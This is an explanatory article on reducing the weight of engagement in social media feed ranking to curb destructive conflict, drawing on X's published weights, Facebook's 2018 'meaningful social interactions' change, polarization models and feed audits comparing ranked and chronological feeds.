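# Reducing the weight of engagement in social media ranking where it feeds destructive conflict

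## How a feed is ranked and which conflicts count as destructive

A social media feed is a list of posts that software selects and orders separately for each user. On most large platforms the order depends mainly on engagement, meaning measurable user actions such as clicking, liking, commenting on, resharing or spending time on a post. The software estimates how likely the user is to take each of these actions and puts the posts most likely to prompt them at the top. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, accept that engagement is often a good guide to what people want, but add that ranking by it can encourage people to produce misleading or outrageous material. This side effect can be serious when the subject is politics, religion or ethnicity, because people also reply to, share or linger over posts they object to.

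In 2023, Jonathan Stray, Ravi Iyer and Helena Puig Larrauri proposed that platforms give engagement less weight where it tends to encourage destructive conflict. "Weight" has a precise meaning in ranking software, and "destructive" has a fairly precise one among people who study conflict.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code for its main feed, so its system is a convenient example. According to documentation from May 2026, the system first gathers candidate posts (X, 2026). Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others come from accounts the user doesn't follow, and a model finds them by searching the whole platform for posts that match the user's past engagement. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from an account the user has blocked or muted.

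A neural network then uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares to estimate, for every remaining post, the probability of each of a long list of actions. These include liking, replying, reposting and following the author, as well as muting, blocking and reporting. The system combines the probabilities into one score per post, sorts by score, keeps the top posts and runs a last filter for spam, gore and deleted material. In the version that X released in August 2026, a few thousand candidates go in, 50 survive scoring and 35 reach the screen, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk-through.

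The combining step is a weighted sum, and its usual name is the value model:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of action)

An engagement weight is the number that multiplies the predicted probability of one action. The network learns to predict the probabilities from data, but people at the company set the weights. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, on a Russian security news site, that X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20 and reporting the post −234.

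JOPR explains that the weights multiply the probabilities that a particular user will take each action, not counts of past likes or reports. Many readers therefore made a mistake when they divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score noticeably. If a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post, a 2 per cent chance of replying and a one in 2,000 chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.05 to the score, the possible reply adds 0.10 and the possible report subtracts about 0.12.

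Other platforms use different weights. Facebook's 2018 formula, for example, gave comments and reshares more points than likes. Platforms also revise their weights often. Twitter first released its code in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* reports that the published file of weights had already changed once by the time of writing.

Reducing an engagement weight means making one of these multipliers smaller, possibly zero, for some set of posts. The candidates and the predictions stay the same. If the weight on replies falls to zero for posts about an election, the network may still correctly predict that a post will set off a furious thread, but that prediction no longer raises the post in the feed. The post can still rank high because of the other terms in the sum.

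The formula allows a weight to differ between posts, and X already varies one. In the August code, the weight on a reply rises from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies and, by X's own description, leaves predicted replies out of their scores. Mick could not confirm that the rule is live because one switch sits outside the public code, and the rule seems to target bait rather than conflict. But it is the same kind of adjustment that Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri have in mind. A platform like X would have to add a way to recognise the contexts where conflict turns destructive.

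### Destructive and constructive conflict

Both terms come from the American social psychologist Morton Deutsch. In 1969, he called a conflict destructive when it tends to expand and escalate until it no longer depends on what started it. The parties give up persuasion and conciliation for threats, coercion and deception. Within each side, the pressure to agree grows, and militant members take over leadership from conciliatory ones.

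Deutsch had seen this on a smaller scale in experiments with groups of students, some given competitive rewards and others cooperative ones. All the groups had disagreements. According to HuffPost's *When does Conflict Move in a Good or Bad Direction?*, students in the competitive groups tended to treat them as win-lose struggles, becoming defensive and attacking, while those in the cooperative groups treated them as problems to solve together. Deutsch's idea of constructive conflict resembles the cooperative groups' approach. Results from a classroom may not carry over to a platform with hundreds of millions of users, but the experiments are relevant to ranking because the groups differed in what their members stood to gain, and a value model also determines what people stand to gain from a quarrel.

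Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, distinguishes conflicts by how opponents regard each other. In antagonistic conflict, they see each other as enemies to destroy, while in what Mouffe calls agonistic conflict, they see each other as adversaries whose position they fight but whose right to fight back they recognise. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri combine the two traditions, using "destructive conflict" for antagonistic conflict between groups that have come to dislike each other and "constructive conflict" for agonistic conflict about issues.

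On this definition, a bad-tempered argument over a pipeline can be constructive if each camp still accepts the other's right to its view, while a politely worded post that blames an ethnic minority for a crime wave can feed destructive conflict. The label describes a relationship between groups over time, so it is hard to apply to a single post. This makes a classifier difficult to build and helps explain why the three authors direct their proposal at contexts.

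It also follows that the aim cannot be a feed without conflict. Conflict scholars regard conflict as a normal part of how societies change, and sometimes the only way to correct an injustice or hold a government to account. They warn that an absence of open conflict may mean that one side has silenced the other. Stray made the point in an interview with the journalist Justin Hendrix, published as a transcript in *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (Hendrix, 2021). Stray said that conflict resolution tries to end a conflict, whereas conflict transformation, the tradition Stray follows, tries to change how people conduct it. Stray's example was democracy, in which people vote "instead of hitting each other with sticks".

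Hendrix raised the serious objection that polarization may be the wrong worry in a country where democratic institutions are eroding and the harm falls on people of colour, because the problem is then what one side is doing, not the bad feeling between the two. Stray mostly agreed, but answered that a lasting peace has to address the underlying injustice or the fighting will resume. That answer is reasonable, but it leaves a problem for ranking. A group with little power may have few ways to get noticed apart from anger, so a change that reduces the spread of angry posts could hurt it more than its opponents. Deutsch's later book, *Resolution of Conflict*, treats conflict between the weak and the strong as raising special issues.

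Most researchers who test whether a ranking change makes conflict less destructive measure affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. It differs from ideological polarization, the distance between the two sides on policy. Two people can be far apart on abortion and still like each other. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri consider affective polarization a reasonable place to start because it rises well before any violence, as a dispute about something specific turns into a dispute about identity.

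The standard measure of affective polarization is the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks how warmly a person feels towards a group, from 0 to 100. Researchers may report the rating of the opposing party alone or subtract it from the rating of the person's own party. Ratings change little in experiments. In the interview with Hendrix, Stray cited a study in which people subscribed to news sources from the other side for a month, and affective polarization fell by one point. Stray put the long-run rise at about half a point a year, so a one-point drop reverses roughly two years of it. The thermometer cannot show whether feeling warmer towards the other party makes people less willing to support violence.

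### The 2023 proposal

Stray works on recommender systems at the University of California, Berkeley. Iyer is a former Facebook researcher, and Puig Larrauri co-founded Build Up, a peacebuilding organisation. They propose that platforms give engagement signals less weight when selecting content in contexts where engagement tends to reward producing destructive conflict. Of the six strategies they set out, they thought this one had the most evidence behind it. They do not claim that social media is the main cause of conflict, or that its harms exceed its benefits.

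The proposal mainly concerns comments, replies, reshares and time spent, because none of these carries a clear judgement of value. A person can share a post to endorse it or to mock it, and the value model adds the same amount either way. This hardly matters for a recipe. On a sensitive topic, according to the proposal, it gives anyone who wants an audience a reason to provoke, and time spent may be impossible to use without this effect. The proposal would reduce the weight of engagement only in contexts where it has this tendency, which somebody has to establish.

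Platforms have mostly dealt with conflict through content moderation, which means finding posts that break a rule and removing or restricting them. The main objection to this approach is that it touches only the small share of material that objectively violates a policy, and people can escalate a conflict a long way without violating anything. Fear can drive escalation as effectively as hatred, and a post about crime or protecting children may be both frightening and legitimate. In Lebanon, Build Up traced posts that blamed Syrian refugees in general terms for the country's failings, while United Nations agencies were reporting rising tension between refugees and their hosts. The timing does not prove that the posts caused the tension, but they are examples of the material at issue, much of which a rule against hate speech or incitement would probably miss.

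Widening the rules to catch such posts would create other problems. Moderators and classifiers make mistakes at different rates in different languages, so in a conflict between two language groups, one side will always have grounds to complain of bias. Removing posts can also confirm a group's belief that the powerful want to silence it. And it doesn't change the incentive to provoke, so the next provocative post, worded a little more carefully, does just as well. The authors accept that moderation may be necessary when a conflict is at a violent peak, but they argue for acting earlier, by changing how posts are ranked.

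A platform that reduces weights can still misjudge which posts fall in a sensitive context, but its mistakes do less harm. If a classifier wrongly labels a gardening post as political, the post loses the points it would have earned from predicted comments, but it stays on the platform, where anyone can find it.

On X, moderation works through filters that decide whether a post can appear at all, while the proposal changes the sum that decides the order of posts. The proposal also differs from demotion, in which a platform lowers the whole score of a post it has judged undesirable. Mick reports that X's code contains a demotion rule, switched off, that would take 70 per cent off the score of a stranger's post with more than seven reposts per hundred likes. With a reduced weight, nobody has to judge the individual post. Every post in the context loses points from the same source, and the posts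 that depended on it most fall furthest.

Reducing the weight of engagement in ranking political posts is a different policy from showing users less politics, but the first can cause the second. If a platform deletes the comment and reshare terms from the scores of political posts without replacing them, those scores drop relative to everything else in the feed, and political posts rank lower overall. A team that wants to change only which political posts come first has to make up the lost points some other way, for instance with survey answers about what users value or with bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that people on different sides approve of.

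Some newer work gives users control over ranking. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that Stray and Renée DiResta built so that people can see how their own ranking works and change it. MySky may well improve the feeds of the people who use it. The 2023 proposal, however, depends on the platform acting, because politicians and publishers who write to provoke are responding to the whole audience, and a few thousand people with better settings will not change their incentives.

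A chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, goes further than any of these because it uses no predictions or weights. Researchers often use one as a baseline for judging a ranked feed. It is a blunt remedy because it drops engagement even on subjects where engagement is a decent guide to what people want, along with the negative weights that push down posts a reader would probably block or report.

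## Why ranking by engagement rewards divisive posts

In January 2018, Facebook raised the weight of comments, reactions and reshares in its News Feed, and leaked company documents record much of what followed. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave the feed a new goal, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, and cited research that contact with friends and family does more for people's well-being than passively watching videos. The company also had a business reason. Hagey and Horwitz write in a 2021 Wall Street Journal report, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

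Under the MSI point system, a like earned one point, a reaction or plain reshare earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the total for how closely the people were connected.

Posts by publishers and politicians gained mainly through downstream MSI, the part of the score that rewarded a post for comments and shares expected further along a chain of reshares. According to an internal document quoted in *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026), the score gave a New York Times post credit for the chance that a user would reshare it and that friends would then react to it, comment on it or pass it on again, but not for the chance that the user would like it.

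The change worked by the company's own measures. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Yet when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. Three mechanisms help explain how a feed can get more engagement and still be worse: people engage with posts they object to, the most active users tend to have the most extreme views, and publishers and political parties adapt what they post to whatever spreads.

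### Engagement from people who object

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed Facebook about a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. If half of those comments counted as significant, they had the same weight as 240,000 likes before Facebook applied the multipliers.

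When an annoyed reader comments on a post, the platform records only that this reader comments on that sort of post, so it ranks the next one like it higher in the feeds of similar readers. Some of them also comment to object, which confirms the ranking model's prediction that they would comment.

Zuckerberg described a similar pattern in a 2018 note quoted by the blog Fulcra. Wherever Facebook drew the line for what it allowed, people engaged more, on average, with posts close to that line, even when they later told the company they didn't like them.

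Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted "out-group" words, which refer to the other political side, such as the names of its politicians, and adjusted for each account's number of followers. Each additional out-group word was associated with about 67 per cent higher odds of a share or retweet. Moral-emotional words, which express a moral judgement with feeling, were associated with only 5 to 17 per cent more shares. Out-group words also strongly predicted angry and laughing reactions.

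A post that names an opponent does not always attack one, though. One of the most shared posts in the sample was a liberal outlet's plain announcement that Donald Trump had been impeached. People who click the angry face under a partisan post are also probably angry with the other party rather than with the post. The figures are therefore better evidence that hostility between groups attracts engagement than that the engagement comes from people who object to the posts.

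The finding that moral-emotional words increase sharing has held up, but the estimated effect has shrunk. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, estimated that each such word increased sharing by 20 per cent. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, pooled the available studies and put the figure at 12 per cent. Burton, Cruz and Hahn, in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, object to the method because correlations and significance tests are poorly suited to such noisy data. These studies are also hard to use for judging ranking, because the platforms were already ranking by engagement when the researchers collected the posts. The share counts therefore partly reflect how widely the software had shown each post.

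Negativity in general may not increase engagement. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, examined six million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries, from 2020 to early 2024. Negative posts got about 15 per cent fewer reactions and 13 per cent fewer comments than other posts, with no clear overall difference in shares. Among posts about political news, negative ones got 18 per cent fewer comments. However, a 2024 study, *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, found that users shared negative articles more than others.

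These findings conflict less with the out-group results than they seem to. A report of a flood is negative but attacks nobody, and a gleeful post about an opponent's humiliation may not register as negative. Talaga and colleagues also studied only news organisations, not politicians or ordinary users. Still, their result is a good reason to distinguish "negative" from "divisive" when deciding what a ranking change should achieve.

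### How the most active users shape everyone's feed

Even if every like and share were sincere, some users would like and share far more than others. Germano and colleagues built a mathematical model of what happens when the most active users also have the most extreme views.

In the model, users look for information about a fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each user starts with an opinion, and each news item takes a position. Opinions and positions both follow bell curves centred on the truth, so moderate users and moderate items are the most common. A user can tell from a headline which side an item is on, but has to click to find out how extreme it is. Most users prefer to click on items from their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top of the list.

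After clicking, a user may "highlight" the item, which stands for liking or sharing it. Users do this only if the item is close to their own opinion, and those far from the centre are more likely to highlight at all. In the simplest version of the formula:

chance that a user highlights suitable items = 1 − e^(−z²/2)

z is the user's distance from the centre in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. The chance is about 3 per cent for a user a quarter of a standard deviation out, 39 per cent at one standard deviation, and 86 per cent at two.

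The platform ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + η, where η (eta) is the extra weight on likes and shares. The next user sees the updated ranking, clicks partly according to position, and so changes it again. Over many rounds, the share of clicks going to items at position y becomes roughly proportional to

(1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

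where f(y) is how common such items are and μ(y) is how many highlights they tend to attract. If η is zero, only f(y) remains and clicks cluster around the truth. As η grows, μ(y) matters more. It has a peak on each side of the centre, because the users who highlight most are out there, and eventually the clicks have two peaks as well.

In the paper's simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased polarization from 1.8 to 2.8, where polarization is the gap between the average item clicked by left-leaning users and the average item clicked by right-leaning users. The average distance between clicked items and the truth rose from 2.4 to 3.6.

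Engagement rises too. The items that keen highlighters like are now near the top, so those users find more to highlight. Everyone else goes on clicking because the model assumes that every user clicks on something, so moderates can't get tired of the feed and leave. On a real platform some might leave, and the gain in engagement could be smaller or temporary.

The result for polarization depends on extreme users highlighting more than others. If everyone is equally likely to highlight, raising η still increases engagement but reduces polarization, because most users are near the centre and push up items near the centre. Germano and colleagues think this describes sport, entertainment and other non-political subjects. They cite data on ten million American Facebook users, where shares of political and world news came disproportionately from the ideological extremes but shares of softer news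 did not. If they are right, the same weight can do harm in one context and good in another, which is the strongest theoretical argument for changing weights by context rather than across the whole feed.

Germano and Gómez also helped to test a version of the model on people, in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first showed 432 Americans lists of ten news reports in random order. Each list covered a single event related to gender policies, vaccination, immigration or climate change. Participants picked one report, read it and said whether they would like or share it. About half of those on the far left and 47 per cent of those on the far right said they would, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of moderates and centrists.

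This supports the assumption about extreme users, but the difference is much smaller than in the formula above, where people near the centre hardly ever highlight anything. The experiment may understate the difference, because every participant had four turns, while an enthusiast on a real platform can take hundreds.

The researchers then recruited 1,534 people whose choices reordered the lists. In one version, everyone saw the same ranking and only clicks counted. In the other, a click counted for one point and a like or share added 100, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning users had separate rankings. In the second version, left- and right-leaning users clicked about 20 per cent more often on extreme reports from their own side and 15 to 20 per cent less often on centrist ones. Centrist reports had an average position of 5.5 in the right-leaning users' ranking, compared with 2.4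 in the shared ranking, while far-right reports averaged 3.2, compared with 7.7. Clicks became more extreme on every topic, though not significantly so on climate change, and polarization did not increase on gender policies.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from the weight on likes and shares, because that weight and the separate rankings were introduced together. The team's simulations varied the two independently, and personalization had the larger effect.

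In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri find only weak evidence that feeds polarize most users by trapping them in a filter bubble, where they see only their own side. Social media tends to broaden the range of news people see. In a 2023 experiment, extra content from the other side had no detectable effect on survey measures of polarization after two months, and in some earlier research such content made polarization worse. Studies of contact between groups may explain these results. They find that contact works best when people cooperate as equals towards a common goal, and a hostile comment thread offers none of those conditions.

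A related theory holds that recommendations lead people down "rabbit holes" to increasingly extreme material. The evidence for it comes partly from tests in which bots clicked on YouTube videos at random. Real users don't click at random, and they watch no more extreme material on YouTube than they consume elsewhere on the web. This research mostly concerns average users, so it doesn't show what happens to the few who go on to commit violence.

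D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people clicked on, not how they felt about the other side, so their result is compatible with the weak evidence for filter bubbles. The model of Germano and colleagues doesn't require a bubble either, because in its basic form everyone sees the same ranking. When likes and shares have a high weight, a left-leaning user who clicks on something from the right is likely to find an extreme example, and so gets a worse impression of the right even though the feed includes both sides.

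### What publishers and parties learned

Peretti also complained that BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals and self-care had trouble spreading after the MSI change, while divisive posts did well, as did junk science, disturbing news and gross images. Staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", he wrote. BuzzFeed was not neutral, since its traffic fell 13 per cent in the first half of 2018. But a publisher that tests its posts constantly is well placed to notice what a ranking system rewards, and Facebook's data scientists took the email seriously. They wrote that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. They proposed weakening downstream MSI, which Facebook did for civic and health posts in 2020.

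Political parties told Facebook much the same. In April 2019, two company researchers reported that the social media team of one Polish party estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80 per cent negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". In Spain, parties said they tried to attack their opponents less harshly but had learned that harsh attacks brought the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had even changed their policy positions to suit what did well on Facebook.

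A Washington Post investigation carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) checked the Polish account against outside data. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender and later a co-author of the six-country study of news posts, found that after 2018 the parties' most shared posts were more likely to be negative. Earlier, both positive and negative posts had done well, so what the parties were rewarded for does seem to have changed.

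It is less clear whether the parties changed in response, and they have a motive to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, well before MSI. The governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. However, Batorski could analyse only official pages, and much of the hostile campaigning happened elsewhere.

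The incentive suited some parties better than others. Confederation, a far-right party, had more Facebook followers than any other Polish party despite having only 11 seats in parliament. The head of its social media team credited its talent for "emotional messages", though its supporters were also younger and keener than most. Anna Sikora of Razem, a left-wing party, said that quoting an opponent's stupid remark reached lots of people, while posts without "blood" rarely got beyond existing supporters.

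Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages in the United States. The researchers thought changes in Facebook's ranking might have doubled the shares of Republican posts relative to Democratic ones by early 2019, but they could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions" and said some partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Facebook's memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, adds that polarization has fallen in several countries where social media use is high, and that polarizing content also circulates on messaging apps that don't rank anything.

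These are good arguments against treating Facebook as the main cause of polarization, but they don't settle whether MSI made it worse than it would otherwise have been. According to the memo, everyone has a "rogue uncle" with extreme opinions, and the change made people more likely to see his posts, which is a partial concession that it did. Lars Backstrom, the Facebook vice president who oversaw ranking, went further in 2021, telling the Journal that the company had come to believe the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

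If publishers and parties adapt to the ranking, experiments on individual users will miss part of the harm. A person who agrees to leave Facebook for a month still hears from politicians who tailor their messages to Facebook, and from friends who repeat what they read there. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri make this argument, which seems right but is hard to test, because a platform-wide change leaves no unaffected users for comparison.

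### Survey evidence and a tax on engagement

Germano and colleagues looked for such a platform-wide effect in surveys from before and after the MSI change. In Italy, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't, from June 2017 to June 2018. After the change, the internet users became about five percentage points more likely, relative to the others, to place themselves outside the moderate centre. The starting figure for the whole sample was 36 per cent. The internet users' affective polarization also rose by 0.067 on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.57, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. The article's text gives the rise as 0.9 of a standard deviation, which its table does not support.

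In a comparison of American Facebook users with users of other social media between 2016 and 2019, the Facebook users became four to seven points more likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, from a starting figure of 19 per cent for the whole sample. The surveys had no suitable measure of affective polarization.

The Italian evidence is weaker than it looks, because the survey did not ask about Facebook, leaving internet use as a proxy, and because Italy held a general election in March 2018. The estimates hold up without the data from January to March, but the shift towards the extremes became statistically significant only from the third month after the change, so it is hard to separate from the election and its aftermath. The American comparison identifies Facebook users directly but relies on six irregularly spaced surveys. In both countries, MSI increased personalization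 as well as changing the weights, so even a real effect would not be due to the weights alone. The results fit the model, but perhaps only make a population-wide effect plausible.

The authors also propose a remedy. In their model, a platform that cares only about engagement keeps raising η without limit, while someone who cares only about misinformation and polarization would set it near zero. They suggest charging the platform a tax, τ, for every like or share, so that it would maximise

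engagement(η) − τ × highlights(η)

A higher η brings more highlights, and the platform now pays tax on each one, so its best choice of η falls as the tax rises. Polarization and misinformation fall too. A regulator would only need to audit counts of likes and shares, which is much easier than dictating the algorithm or judging posts.

The platform might respond by personalizing more heavily, which in the model wins back engagement and increases polarization again. Germano and colleagues accept that a regulator might then have to control both personalization and the weight on engagement. A uniform tax would also discourage likes and shares on non-political subjects, where their model suggests that a high weight does good. They suggest taxing political or health posts more heavily, but someone would then have to decide which posts those are, and taxing engagement was attractive partly because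 it avoided that kind of classification.

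## Testing whether a feed amplifies hostility

When surveys taken before and after a ranking change differ, an election or some other event could explain the difference. An audit tests the narrower question of whether a ranked feed shows people more hostility than they would see without the ranking. Anyone who wants to cut engagement weights should find this out first, because if the ranking adds no hostility, lowering the weights would remove little.

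### How an audit works

An audit needs a baseline, and researchers usually choose a chronological feed. Someone may see many angry posts in their ranked feed because they follow angry people, and the baseline shows how much of the anger comes from that choice. The auditor collects both feeds from the same person at about the same time and labels the posts for anger and hostility. The person says how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see it, and the auditor then compares the two feeds.

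In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's (now X's) ranked feed with a chronological one (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked feed, while the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in shuffled order, so boredom or a bad mood should have affected ratings of both feeds about equally.

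Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the practical details in the appendix to an earlier version of the paper with the same title. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds. Participants could take part up to four times, and the study collected 1,730 usable pairs of feeds. A session took about half an hour and paid $10, so participant payments totaled roughly $20,000, which a university or a regulator could afford.

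For each tweet, participants said whether it was about a political or social issue. If it was, they said which way it leaned, whether it expressed "anger, frustration, or hostility" towards a person or group on the opposing side, and how it made them feel about people on the left and on the right. For every tweet, political or not, they also rated the author's anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, rated their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

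This definition of hostility is broad. It includes a tweet that expresses frustration with a senator's vote, though the tweet may belong to a constructive conflict. An auditor can use these questions to find out whether ranking amplifies anger at opponents, but still has to judge how much of that anger is destructive.

Readers can also misjudge what an author feels, so the researchers had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, answer the same questions about the tweets' content. GPT-4 saw only the text, not images or linked pages, so its mistakes should differ from the readers'. The ranked feed was angrier and more hostile by both sets of labels, although the difference in anger among political tweets was about twice as large with GPT-4's labels.

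The calculation is simple:

effect = average over users of (mean rating in ranked feed − mean rating in chronological feed)

If two of a user's ten ranked tweets are hostile and one of their ten chronological tweets is, that user's difference is 0.1. Non-political tweets count as not hostile, so the effect grows if the ranking shows more political tweets or if it picks more hostile ones. To compare outcomes on different scales, the researchers divided each effect by the standard deviation of users' averages in the chronological feed. Averages vary less than single tweets, so this makes effects look larger than dividing by the standard deviation of individual tweets would, and it helps to look at the raw shares too.

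### What Twitter's ranking added

Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Hostility towards the other side was 0.24 standard deviations higher. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's version of *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 62 per cent of political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger and 46 per cent were hostile to the other side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological feed. The ranking clearly increased both, but most of the hostility would have been there without it.

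After reading ranked tweets, participants felt worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations, and this was true of both left- and right-leaning users. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, anxious or sad, because platforms test whether their rankings bring people back. Participants did report feeling happier, but they also reported feeling angrier, more anxious and sadder.

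Tweets from the other side made up 16 per cent of political tweets in the ranked feed and 11 per cent in the chronological feed, while the share from the reader's own side barely changed. The ranked feed was therefore not a filter bubble. This fits the model by Germano and colleagues, which does not depend on one.

Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the political ones less, by 0.18. On a scale from −1 for "No" to 1 for "Yes", political tweets averaged 0.47 in the ranked feed and 0.52 in the chronological one, so people wanted most of the political tweets they saw in either feed. Ranking by predicted engagement satisfied people slightly less than chronological order did, but only on politics, which is a direct argument for changing the weights by context. Usage figures would not have shown this, since Twitter's own experiments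 found that people spent more time with the ranked feed.

The sample leaned young, about 77 per cent of participants were Democrats or leaned that way, and everyone used Chrome on a computer rather than a phone. An independent audit by Bouchaud and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues cite, also found that Twitter's ranking selected more emotional tweets than a chronological feed, so the basic result probably doesn't depend on this sample.

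### Ranking the same tweets by what people wanted

The researchers also tried a different ranking on the tweets they had already collected. They scored each participant's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference, meaning what people say they want to see when asked, and kept the top ten. "Yes" counted 1, "Indifferent" 0 and "No" −1, with ties broken at random. They then tried a variant that took half a point off any hostile tweet. The appendix by Milli and colleagues gives the averages for all four feeds:

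| Average across all tweets | Chronological | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Share hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Effect on feelings about the other side (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Wanted by the user (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

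Ranking by stated preference removed about three-quarters of the anger and hostility that Twitter's ranking had added, though both remained slightly higher than in the chronological feed. The high scores in the last row are expected, because the researchers used those same answers to choose the tweets.

The improvement came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side still made up 33 per cent of political tweets, compared with 34 per cent in Twitter's ranking, and participants' feelings about the other side were not significantly better. This is a serious drawback for anyone trying to reduce destructive conflict, because each side would have a more pleasant feed but keep reading attacks on the other.

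Agan and colleagues had found the reverse on Facebook, where ranking by engagement showed users more posts from people of their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues suggest that people favour their own party more deliberately than they favour their own race or religion. This could explain the different results, but so could the differences in platform and method between the two studies.

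The variant with the penalty avoided the problem. Preference scores for single tweets differ by whole points, so a half-point penalty mostly just breaks ties, which are common because people can give only three answers. The share of political tweets attacking the other side fell to 17 per cent, and users got as much of what they wanted as before. This is encouraging, but the researchers used people's actual answers, which a platform would have to predict from occasional surveys. On the other hand, the researchers had only twenty tweets to choose from, about half of them picked by the engagement ranking. A platform has thousands and might find more civil tweets from the other side.

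### Why a chronological feed is not neutral

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, and people find many of those accounts through the ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched the algorithm on for some X users and off for others for seven weeks, and found that it changed whom people followed. The chronological feed also contains posts by politicians and publishers who may have learned to write for the ranking. If the ranking has favoured hostile accounts and posts for years, some of its effect is already in the chronological feed, and an audit that uses that feed as a baseline will understate the ranking's total effect.

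Other differences between the feeds could bias an audit the opposite way. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often and shows only accounts the user follows, while Twitter's ranked feed also included tweets from other accounts. Some of the extra hostility may therefore have come from those added tweets rather than from the engagement weights, in which case cutting the weights would not remove it.

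An audit also measures exposure and immediate reactions, not lasting attitudes. A participant who says a tweet made them feel worse about Republicans may no longer feel that way the next morning. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor an experiment on Facebook and Instagram found a significant effect on affective polarization. A company could still reasonably act on exposure alone, particularly if users say they would rather not see the posts.

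### Replies and disagreement on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the signal behind the mismatch between what people want and what they get. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's Following feed, which contains posts from followed accounts, and their "For You" feed, which the algorithm ranks. They then measured which posts from followed accounts the algorithm was more likely to promote. Limiting the comparison to followed accounts avoids the problem of strangers' posts.

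The study measured values rather than hostility. Participants filled in a survey on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed. For each person, the researchers then calculated the correlation between the order of the 19 values in the survey and their order in the feed. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means they are opposite.

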